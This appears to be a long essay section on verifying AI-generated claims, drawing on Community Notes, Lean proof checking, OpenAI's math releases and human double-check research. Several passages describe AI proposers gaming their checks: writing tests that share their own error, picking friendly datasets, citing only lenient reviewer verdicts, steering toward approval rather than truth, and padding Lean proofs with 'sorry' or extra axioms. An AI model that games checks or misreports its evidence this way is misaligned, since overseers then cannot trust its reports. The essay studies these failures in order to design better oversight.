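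This advantage exists only for errors that depend on viewpoint. The false note about payments has no political slant, so two engineers with opposite politics could both believe the outdated page. A team could still use the leniency term for claims like this, since it discounts approval from a witness that approves nearly everything.

### Accuracy, spread and delay

In the original evaluation, *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik and colleagues surveyed people who were shown posts with randomly assigned annotations. The annotations that the algorithm had selected did better on the study's main measures than both the average annotation and those chosen by simpler crowd methods.

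Later studies examined notes on the live platform. Allen and colleagues, as summarised by Miller and colleagues, found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That is encouraging, but these topics have plenty of authoritative sources. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average.

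Those reductions apply only to posts that receive a visible note, and most proposed notes never become visible. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports, using public data from September 2025 to March 2026, that X showed 8.9% of human notes and 18.0% of AI notes. Among notes that reached a verdict of helpful or not helpful, 68.5% of human notes and 88.8% of AI notes were rated helpful. Together, these figures imply that only about 13% of human notes and 20% of AI notes reached a verdict, while the rest were still waiting for enough ratings or agreement.

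Verdicts were also slow for social media, taking a median of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI writers can draft quickly, but they have to wait for posts to reach them. In June 2026, the median post was about three hours old in the largest feed that X offers them and about ten hours old in the smallest, where user demand for a note was strongest.

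#### Did people prefer the AI notes?

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. AI notes appeared twice as successful in R Street Institute's comparison, but the humans and programs in it were writing about different posts.

Timing explains part of this reversal. People could write a note on a post at once, but X offered the post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. Li and Bakker therefore also analysed the 108,169 individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher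 among right-leaning raters.

They then recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes had a higher average quality score, 0.21 against 0.18, but the number that passed the threshold did not differ significantly. The AI writer was at least competitive with volunteers on the same material. All these results measure what raters thought of the notes, which may differ from whether the notes were true.

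### True notes that one side rejects

The score cannot be used to tell a slanted note from an accurate one that one side dislikes. If everyone on one side rates a true note helpful and the other side's average rating is 0.3, the note's quality in the simplified model is 0.25 and X does not show it. X can show a false note that appeals equally to both sides.

Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, encountered the first problem with an AI writer she built for the 2026 American midterm elections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes a viral false claim that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. People and programs proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts about it, and about 2% had reached helpful status when she checked. Her own program's note had received five ratings. She also cites a study of 1.9 million notes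 from 13 countries, published in *Science Advances* in July, which found that the system systematically struggled to surface corrections on polarising subjects and attributed this to the design of the consensus rule.

The rule also affects what people and programs write about. X restricts AI writers whose notes seldom succeed, so DiResta's program began writing about health to improve its record. Its notes on harmless topics such as the causes of body odour did well, while its notes on the safety of COVID vaccines got a hostile reception. Writers that could lose their quota therefore have a reason to avoid the disputes where a correction might matter most.

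DiResta still sees a benefit in the rule, because a correction that passes it can have legitimacy with people who distrust professional fact-checkers. That is a good reason to use the rule for public corrections on contested subjects, but not for a team's technical notes, where a specialist with a test system can settle the question and nobody needs to win over an opposing camp.

The model also reduces each person's outlook to one number, as *Community Notes by X* explains. American raters on the left and right might agree about a foreign conflict because one side has no supporters among them. The algorithm would count this as agreement across a divide, even though the conflict doesn't divide people into left and right. X has partly addressed this by adding separate models for groups of users. According to the scoring code, a group's model applies only when at least 80% of a note's ratings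 come from that group. This helps if the groups match the dispute, but each group's model still reduces each person's outlook to one number.

### Raters who coordinate

Requiring approval from both sides makes it harder to promote a false note than to block a true one. A group promoting a false note needs raters on both sides of the model's divide, so some of its members must first build a voting record that resembles their opponents'. The scoring code also sets "minority net helpful ratings" to 4, which, judging by the name, is the minimum net approval required from the side with fewer raters.

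Blocking a note takes far fewer ratings. In the worked example, one more "not helpful" rating from the second side would reduce note B's score to 0.38 and hide it. With ten times as many raters in the same proportions, eight hostile ratings would hide it. These figures assume that the saboteurs look like ordinary raters. If they rate everything as unhelpful, the model will treat them as harsh raters and discount their votes, but they can avoid this by rating other notes normally.

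Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* documents such a campaign. A Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate down a note correcting a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had gained "helpful" status about three hours after its author proposed it, and lost it after about 24 hours. The timing does not prove that the appeal caused the change. Reporters found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another had urged subscribers to rate notes down. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates a minority of raters who deliberately rate helpful notes down.

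### A flood of proposals

A program can draft notes far faster than volunteers can rate them. During four weeks in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so they had little chance of appearing however good they were. When volunteers spend time rating weak AI notes, better notes can wait longer for ratings.

X limits this in two stages. A new AI writer first submits 50 notes that human raters do not see. Automatic checks test whether the links work, whether the language is abusive, and whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that began this trial, 32 later published a note for rating.

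After that, an AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by all notes that count. Notes without a verdict count only after they have ten ratings. If 100 notes count, 15 of them helpful and 5 unhelpful, the hit rate is 10% and the writer can submit up to 50 notes a day. At 20%, the limit is 500. If at least eight of a writer's last ten notes with a verdict were judged "not helpful", its limit drops to two a day.

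X runs the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, which filters its work before asking people to rate it. In June, its largest feed contained 682,889 posts. One model narrowed these to 116,649, and the writer drafted notes for 76,787 of them. After further checks, it submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and X showed a submitted note on 946 of those. The program also monitors incoming ratings and can delete a note after as few as three if it predicts the note will fail.

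| Community Writer's share, June 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes shown | 52% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

So far, these controls seem to have kept the volume of AI proposals from exhausting the raters. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day, from all writers, was 86% higher in September 2026 than before AI writers joined. The system's operators made this before-and-after comparison, and other changes on the platform may have contributed to the increase. People are also still needed as writers, since 30% of posts with a visible note had no AI proposal.

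Early deletion can remove a note that later raters could have come to support, because the first three raters may not represent them. The share of ratings does not reflect this loss. The deletion model does consider how raters from different viewpoints voted. A deleted note also still counts against the writer's quota, so the program cannot use deletion to erase its failures.

### When the proposer learns what ratifiers like

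X now runs both the largest proposer and the rule that decides which notes appear, which raises a concern about favouritism. Miller and colleagues point out that the Community Writer uses the public interface, obeys the same quotas as other AI writers, and has open-source code. Outsiders can also inspect the scoring algorithm and its data. This makes secret favouritism harder, and the human raters still decide.

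Collaborative Notes, a newer feature, makes the division between proposers and ratifiers less clear. An AI program drafts a note, and contributors both rate it and suggest changes, according to Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes*. A system that strictly separated the roles would ignore ratings from anyone whose suggestions went into the note.

The Community Writer can also learn from its ratifiers. One of its two writing models was specially trained on what people previously found helpful, and another component compares each draft with recent successes and failures. Both should make its notes clearer and better sourced, but they also reward whatever else wins approval, such as avoiding facts that one side dislikes. Rising approval rates alone therefore cannot show that the program is becoming more accurate. To find out, people who took no part in the rating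 would have to check a random sample of its notes, including those that never appeared, against the evidence.

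## Checks that do not rest on a model's opinion

The payment team can test its note by sending one of its own payments through the live system twice and counting the charges. If there are two charges, the note is false, even if every model on the panel rates retries as safe.

A test payment can expose false notes in a way that another vote can't, because the number of charges does not depend on what the witnesses believe. In the earlier model of common votes, even a rule requiring unanimity promoted 8.0% of false notes. If a test payment exposes 95% of the false notes that the panel approves, that rate falls to 0.4%.

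The test payment is a small experiment. Other checks of this kind include proof checkers, replays of a program in a clean environment, and held-out tests on cases the proposer has never seen.

| Check | What goes in | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a formal proof | The statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what its author meant, and whether it matters |
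| Program replay | The code, its inputs and the versions of its tools | The program gives the reported output | Whether the program computes the right thing, and whether the output supports the conclusion |
| Held-out test | A finished program or prediction, and unseen cases | How often it is right on cases like these | Cases of other kinds |
| Physical experiment | A prediction, a procedure and something to measure | What happened under those conditions | Other conditions, faulty instruments and other explanations |

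Repeated attempts weaken some of these checks but not others. A formal proof that passes on the thousandth attempt is as valid as one that passes on the first. But if each faulty program has a 5% chance of passing a held-out test by luck, 20 of them have a 64% chance of producing at least one pass. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean files in August 2026, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve. That number matters for judging the model, but it does not affect whether the proofs are valid.

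### What a proof checker accepts

To prove a theorem in Lean, a model first writes it as a formal statement, with an exact definition of every object in it. The model then writes a proof, usually as a series of commands that Lean expands into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of the logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. This check applies whether a faulty step comes from a model's error, an attempt to deceive, or a bug elsewhere in Lean.

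An accepted file can still prove less than it seems to. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that Lean's main mathematical library uses three standard axioms, but a file can declare more. If an added axiom amounts to the theorem itself, the proof assumes its conclusion. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean then accepts everything built on that step. Some shortcuts leave part of the checking to the compiler, so readers have to trust more code.

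Software can find all of these. The verifier in *EULER*, the system for mathematical discovery described earlier, recompiles each Lean project in isolation, looks for missing steps and lists the axioms that a theorem relies on. It ignores the proposer's report that the run succeeded. Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement means what the proposer says it does.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

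The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. In formal terms, for every number *n* there is a larger number *p* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. Suppose a model writes this instead:

```lean
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ (p.Prime ∨ (p + 2).Prime)
```

The symbol ∨ means "or", but the twin prime conjecture needs "and". Euclid showed that there is always a larger prime, and any such prime satisfies the first half of the "or". A valid proof therefore takes only a few lines, and Lean will accept it under the name "twin_primes".

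Mistranslation seems to be common. *EULER* cites a test by Ke Zhang and colleagues of 400 graduate-level statements translated into Lean. Of these, 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% were rated faithful by consensus. If all the faithful ones compiled, about a third of the statements that compiled were mistranslated.

Even when the formal statement is correct, an accepted Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a wrong proof of a true theorem into Lean. The theorem was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The written proof factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial is 1. The model instead used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted that proof.

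The same gap appeared in a much more prominent result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a paper with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper and the Lean version do not match. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

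A gate should therefore promote the formal statement, not the accompanying manuscript. A mathematician who used the paper's four-derivative estimate would be relying on something Lean had never checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. A mathematician can still compare a single theorem with its translation, and that is usually far less work than following the proof.

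A proof checker such as Lean also doesn't test whether a result is new, so it would accept a correct proof of a problem that had already been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the solutions were already in the literature. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the site's owner didn't know of a solution.

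### How EULER admits a result

*EULER* tries to solve a problem in one field of mathematics by restating it in another that has better tools. It then has to translate the result back to the original problem, which adds another step where it can end up proving the wrong statement.

Its central updater checks a claim's version, scope, dependencies and evidence, whether any translation is faithful, and whether partial results fit together. The requirements depend on the type of claim.

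| Claim | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Finite counterexample | A replay gives the same result, and the example meets the conjecture's assumptions |
| General theorem | Usually, independent review by mathematicians |
| Formal result offered as the answer to the original problem | Lean's acceptance, a faithful statement, and a check that the partial results cover the whole problem |

One of its counterexamples shows why the first row can be so short. A conjecture by Zhao concerns lists of elements from a finite group, a set whose elements can be added like hours on a clock. In one case, it implies that every list of 12 elements contains a selection of at most nine elements that add up to zero. EULER found a list of 12 and had a program check all 4,095 possible selections. Every selection that added up to zero had exactly ten elements, so the conjecture is false.

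The first version of that program wrongly treated repeated elements as one, and replaying it would have reproduced the error. A test that converted the encoded list back to the original exposed it. After the correction, a second program repeated the calculation and a person checked the example against each condition of the conjecture.

The EULER team evaluated the system on 120 recent conjectures, which it fixed before the search began. It reports 10 proofs, 3 refutations, 27 results that needed extra assumptions and 18 that covered only part of the problem. Of the rest, 59 remained unresolved and 3 ended in wrong conclusions, which reviewers rejected and the system did not admit. Lean checked the critical steps of three of the 13 full solutions, and an independent program reproduced another three. The other seven, more than half, relied on human judgement through separate checks by two mathematicians.

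All three wrong conclusions started from valid results about the restated problem. Two were broader than their proofs supported, and the third relied on a reversed implication. If the original claim implies the restated one, disproving the restated claim also disproves the original, but proving the restated claim does not prove the original.

The team then took 26 results that had passed a check in the second field and compared rules for carrying them back.

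| Rule | Correct conclusions accepted | Wrong conclusions accepted | Results held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check in the second field alone | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| EULER's tests of the link between the problems as well | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Strict certification | 12 | 0 | 14 |

Ten of the 26 valid results would therefore have led to a false conclusion about the original problem. The extra tests caught seven of these but also rejected three good results. These numbers are small, and in full runs of the system, adding the tests reduced wrong conclusions from nine to three, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the problems came from combinatorics, where programs can often check examples exhaustively, so other fields may have fewer easy ways to catch mistakes.

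### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced them after the company gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was providing Lean versions of "many" of the proofs and would add more. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. A company representative had said that about half of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures may measure different things.

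A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some to repair proofs or correct statements. Fakti.bg repeats OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the sign error, but Infobae credits outside experts.

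Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and Infobae reports that one had a formal verification. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority that have no Lean versions.

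An earlier release supports his caution. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After experts responded, the company thought at least five attempts were likely to be correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports.

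The experts also have to be able to read the proofs. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The article's writer also asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results and got a reply describing it as "a serious hallucination". That reply is another model's opinion, so it doesn't establish whether the result is correct.

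A formal proof makes an obvious difference here. The collection includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that humans appeared to understand almost none of the proofs yet. But he was "pretty sure" of this one because it had a Lean certificate. People can check the formal theorem's statement long before they understand why the theorem is true.

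Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. A gate could go further and keep the rest as proposals until someone had formalised or reviewed them. Formalising need not take the proposer prohibitively long. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, although this is only one case.

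OpenAI arranged more outside review for some of the results it announced later in October. Three complexity theorists agreed to check its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast certain problems can be solved. Two of them helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version immediately, at the theorists' request. But the company has withheld a 1,147-page proof about quantum field theory while five physicists decide what to do with it, so nobody else can check it until they release it.

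### When the code works but the conclusion doesn't

Most research can't be reduced to a formal theorem, and replaying its code checks only part of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing time for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

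The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was sound. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without human help and supplied code that reproduced their results, so both papers would have passed a replay. But after a few ways of detecting a change in data from a model's internal signals failed, one agent concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

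The agents also had access to AI reviews. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. A gate should record every verdict itself, so that a proposer cannot choose which ones to mention.

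The graders may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Two papers are also a small sample. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools, the results were similar. They planned further tests with newer models, which may do better.

### Tests that the proposer writes

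A test is a much weaker check if the proposer writes it. Suppose the agent that believes duplicate payments are harmless builds a simulated payment system to test its note. It expects the real system to ignore duplicates, so it makes the simulation ignore them too. The agent sends a payment twice, sees one charge and reports that the note has passed, and anyone who replays the test will get the same result.

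Suppose a test would normally expose 95% of false notes. If the proposer's mistake carries over into the test for 60% of those notes, the test exposes only 38%. The rate of false promotions in the earlier example then falls from 8.0% to 5.0%, instead of to 0.4%. This can happen unintentionally, but a proposer that gains from approval could also write an easy test on purpose.

Choosing the data can have the same effect. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied tested their ideas on small datasets the agents had picked by hand or generated. One agent's own AI reviewer called the selection "the friendliest possible case".

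It also helps to decide what will count as success before the proposer has an answer. *EULER* solved 13 problems and drew three wrong conclusions when it tested the link between two problems before searching for a solution. When it ran the same tests afterwards, it solved 11 and drew seven wrong conclusions. The team thinks this is partly because a system that already has an answer is more likely to adjust the link to fit it. Testing late also let the system waste effort on unsuitable approaches.

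For the payment note, somebody other than the proposer should write the test, and the proposer should not have permission to edit it. A second agent running on the same model might build the same belief into the test, so a trial on the live system is better than any simulation. The team should also run the test on a copy of the system that is known to charge twice, to confirm that the test fails when the error is present.

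### Claims without a mechanical check

Suppose the next proposed note is that the shop should change its payment provider. A program can calculate the fees on last year's sales, and a trial can measure how often payments fail. But next year's fees can only be forecast, and the team has to decide for itself how many lost sales would justify the trouble of switching.

Public policy raises the same problem on a larger scale. A claim that a tax cut will create jobs may depend on what would have happened without it, which no one can observe. Researchers can compare regions or run a limited trial, but they have to argue that the comparison is fair and that the result applies elsewhere. They can eventually check a forecast against what happened, but often only after people have had to act on it.

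A gate can still treat the parts of such a claim separately. It can promote the calculated fees and measured failure rates after mechanical checks, and label the recommendation as a judgement, with the names of those who approved it. Checking the judgement properly takes a lot of expert time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed days of work from experts on that exact question.

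## Separation of duties and double checks in human organisations

Organisations have long required a second person to approve judgements such as a recommendation to change payment providers. The second person may catch an error. The first person may take more care, or give up a planned fraud, because someone else will check the work. Anyone who still wants to cheat has to recruit an accomplice. Studies of factories, bribery and hospitals have tested these effects separately, with very different results.

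### Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, although other rules are meant to keep their duties separate. No firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off an auditor that files false reports.

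In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year trial with 473 factories, putting a randomly chosen half under new rules and leaving the rest under the usual system. Near the end of the second year, engineering colleges repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories under the usual system. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of factories were above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeated readings were above it. Auditors put 73% of factories just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Some had probably taken no measurements, because factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper one would often have cost more than that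 to carry out.

The new rules for the other half of the factories changed four things.

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checks the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineers, who repeat a random 20% of readings without warning |
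| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited factories under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The improvement therefore seems not to have come only from better auditors being more willing to work under the new rules. The same firms evidently knew how to measure pollution honestly and did so when it was in their interest.

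About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new rules also had lower pollution than the control factories, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few control factories had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

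Deterrence explains these results better than detection alone. The engineers repeated only one reading in five, but if an auditor invented five readings, there was a 67% chance that the engineers would repeat at least one of them. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at factories under the usual system after engineers made surprise visits there.

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had their own effect, but that step had no randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business, even if some measurements were repeated. The rules did not end false reporting,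 as auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

### Whether two officials are harder to bribe than one

Anti-corruption guidelines often recommend the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to agree to a decision. If one official would go along with a corrupt deal 25% of the time, two independent officials would both do so about 6% of the time.

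*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich. One player sent an official a bribe, which the experiment tripled. The official could refuse it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units and gave the briber 16, but took 24 from outsiders. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who never returned the favour could expect smaller bribes later.

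In some groups, two officials both had to approve the favour. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, each learned the other's choice and they chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and any remaining disagreement blocked the favour.

| | One official | Two officials, each paid the full bribe | Two officials sharing the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds that ended in a corrupt favour | 25% | 47% | 42% |
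| Rounds in which both officials wanted the favour from the start | – | 24% | 22% |
| Rounds in which they first disagreed | – | 32% | 39% |
| Disagreements that ended in a favour | – | 73% | 53% |

Adding a second official with a veto made corruption more common. The official who wanted to grant the favour usually persuaded the other, mostly by pointing out that more bribes would follow. Only about 12% of statements in their messages mentioned the harm to outsiders. Pairs also bargained better than lone officials. They seemed to return fewer favours for small bribes, and they returned more for large ones, which gave the briber a reason to pay more.

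If the rule had counted only the officials' first choices, the favour would have gone ahead in 24% or 22% of rounds, about as often as with one official. This estimate is rough, because the officials might have chosen differently if their first choice had been final, and they had often discussed earlier rounds. Still, almost half of the corrupt favours came from rounds in which one official had initially opposed the favour.

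Frank, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals. This was true of both bribers and officials, and in both China and Germany, although German women were less corrupt in groups than alone.

The groups in both experiments could communicate. In a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) tested whether that mattered. A firm could offer a fixed bribe to two officials, and the bribe worked only if both accepted. When the officials could not communicate, each accepted about 50% of bribes and both accepted 25%, as expected if they decided independently. When they could chat for 30 seconds, each accepted about 52%, but both accepted 41%. Both also refused more often, in 38% of cases instead of 25%. Applying the formula for error correlation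 to these choices gives a correlation of zero without communication and nearly 0.6 with it.

The participants received snacks instead of money, and the harm to society consisted of tearing up a blank sheet of paper, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often real officials take bribes. It does suggest that conversation weakens the rule because officials stop acting separately, since individual officials were hardly more willing to accept a bribe.

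In another experiment that Horten summarises, two potential bribers had to agree without talking to each other. The rule made no difference when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found that requiring two people reduced corruption by making the outcome less certain. The benefit disappeared when the briber used an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept. A second approver is therefore an obstacle mainly when a cheat cannot find out in advance whether that person will cooperate.

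### Double checks on hospital wards

Hospitals commonly require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before the patient receives it. A nurse who gives the wrong drug has usually made an honest mistake, so the second nurse helps mainly by catching errors.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. That is a 29% reduction, but at those rates it takes about 1,160 double checks to prevent one more error. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference was clinically important. A second check might be worth the effort for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, but probably not for every tablet.

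Koyama and colleagues reviewed the wider research on double checking in 2020. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that the review found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer errors than single checking. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* states the conclusion more strongly, describing double checking as ineffective. The weaker wording is safer because most of the comparisons had not defined an independent check or had not measured how often nurses carried one out, and a study cannot establish whether a check works if nurses seldom perform it.

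Two signatures on a chart do not show whether the second check was independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the second nurse confirms what the first has already concluded. If a nurse holds up a syringe and says, "That's five milligrams, isn't it?", the colleague is likely to look for five milligrams. In an independent check, the colleague would read the prescription, work out the dose and compare the answer with the syringe.

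Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses in a children's hospital. The nurses usually carried out the required double checks, but rarely did so independently. Primed checks, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, brought no clear reduction in errors compared with single checks. The study was observational, so differences between the medicines or patients may have affected the comparison. But because the researchers watched the checks directly, they could record whether each one was independent, which a signature doesn't show.

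*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation of giving opioids in which the typical participant performed only one of the seven steps in a double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% did, and fewer than 30% completed any of the others. Participants also missed errors that a careful second look might have caught. Only 55% noticed a documented allergy, and 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the record.

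Many lapses in double-checking have ordinary causes. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Having a second nurse can also make the first less careful, because each may feel that the other is responsible. In Gujarat, the possibility of a second measurement made auditors more accurate. But they had no say in who repeated their work, did not know when it would happen, and could later lose money if their readings were wrong.

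#### Two readers for one mammogram

Breast screening is better suited to independent checks, because two radiologists can examine the same image without seeing each other's conclusions. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and resolve disagreements through discussion or a third reading.

MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, compared this practice with AI-supported reading. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. In the final results, cancers that appeared between screening appointments were no more common with AI support, within the margin the trial had set in advance, although radiologists made far fewer readings.

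The trial supports reserving the second human reading for the cases that most need it, much as Semantic Quorum Assurance assigns more validators to riskier changes. It does not show that an AI system can replace an independent witness, because a radiologist still read every image and could see what the system had marked. Screening programmes can also follow women for years and count the cancers they missed, but the payment team will find it much harder to compare panels if nobody later discovers which of its promoted notes were false.

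### How an extra safeguard can reduce safety

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding safeguards can make a system less safe, for example by introducing a common cause of failure. He wrote mainly about protecting nuclear facilities, where guards protect against thieves but could also help them. If each guard had a 1% chance of being willing to help a thief, a site with five guards would have about a 5% chance of employing at least one such person, and a site with 20 guards about 18%.

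Sagan also warned about shirking. Suppose one careful nurse misses 10% of errors. Two equally careful nurses who check independently would miss only 1%. But if each relies on the other and misses 35%, together they miss about 12%, more than one careful nurse would. The pair does better than one careful nurse only if each misses less than about 32%.

His remaining concern was overconfidence, because people who believe they are well protected may take greater risks. The payment team's agents could start submitting careless notes because they expect the panel to catch the mistakes. If 10% of notes were false without a gate, then with the independent witnesses described earlier and a three-of-five rule, carelessness would have to raise that share to about 66% before 10% of the promoted notes were false. Only beyond that point would the gate do more harm than good. The margin would be much smaller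 if the witnesses made the same mistakes.

These dangers depend on how a safeguard works, so they are not a reason to reject all second checks. Adding a guard increases the risk of theft if he can open the store alone, but much less if two guards must open it together. Shirking is less likely when an organisation can tell who missed an error and that person has something to lose. To catch overconfidence, a team can track the share of proposals that are false as well as the share of promotions that are false, which shows when proposers become less careful.

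Sagan's argument is also a reason not to respond to every failure by adding another approval. If two nurses missed a dosing error because the second simply confirmed the first one's answer, a third nurse who does the same will add little. The hospital would do better to have the second nurse calculate the dose before seeing the first nurse's result.

### What carries over to AI witnesses

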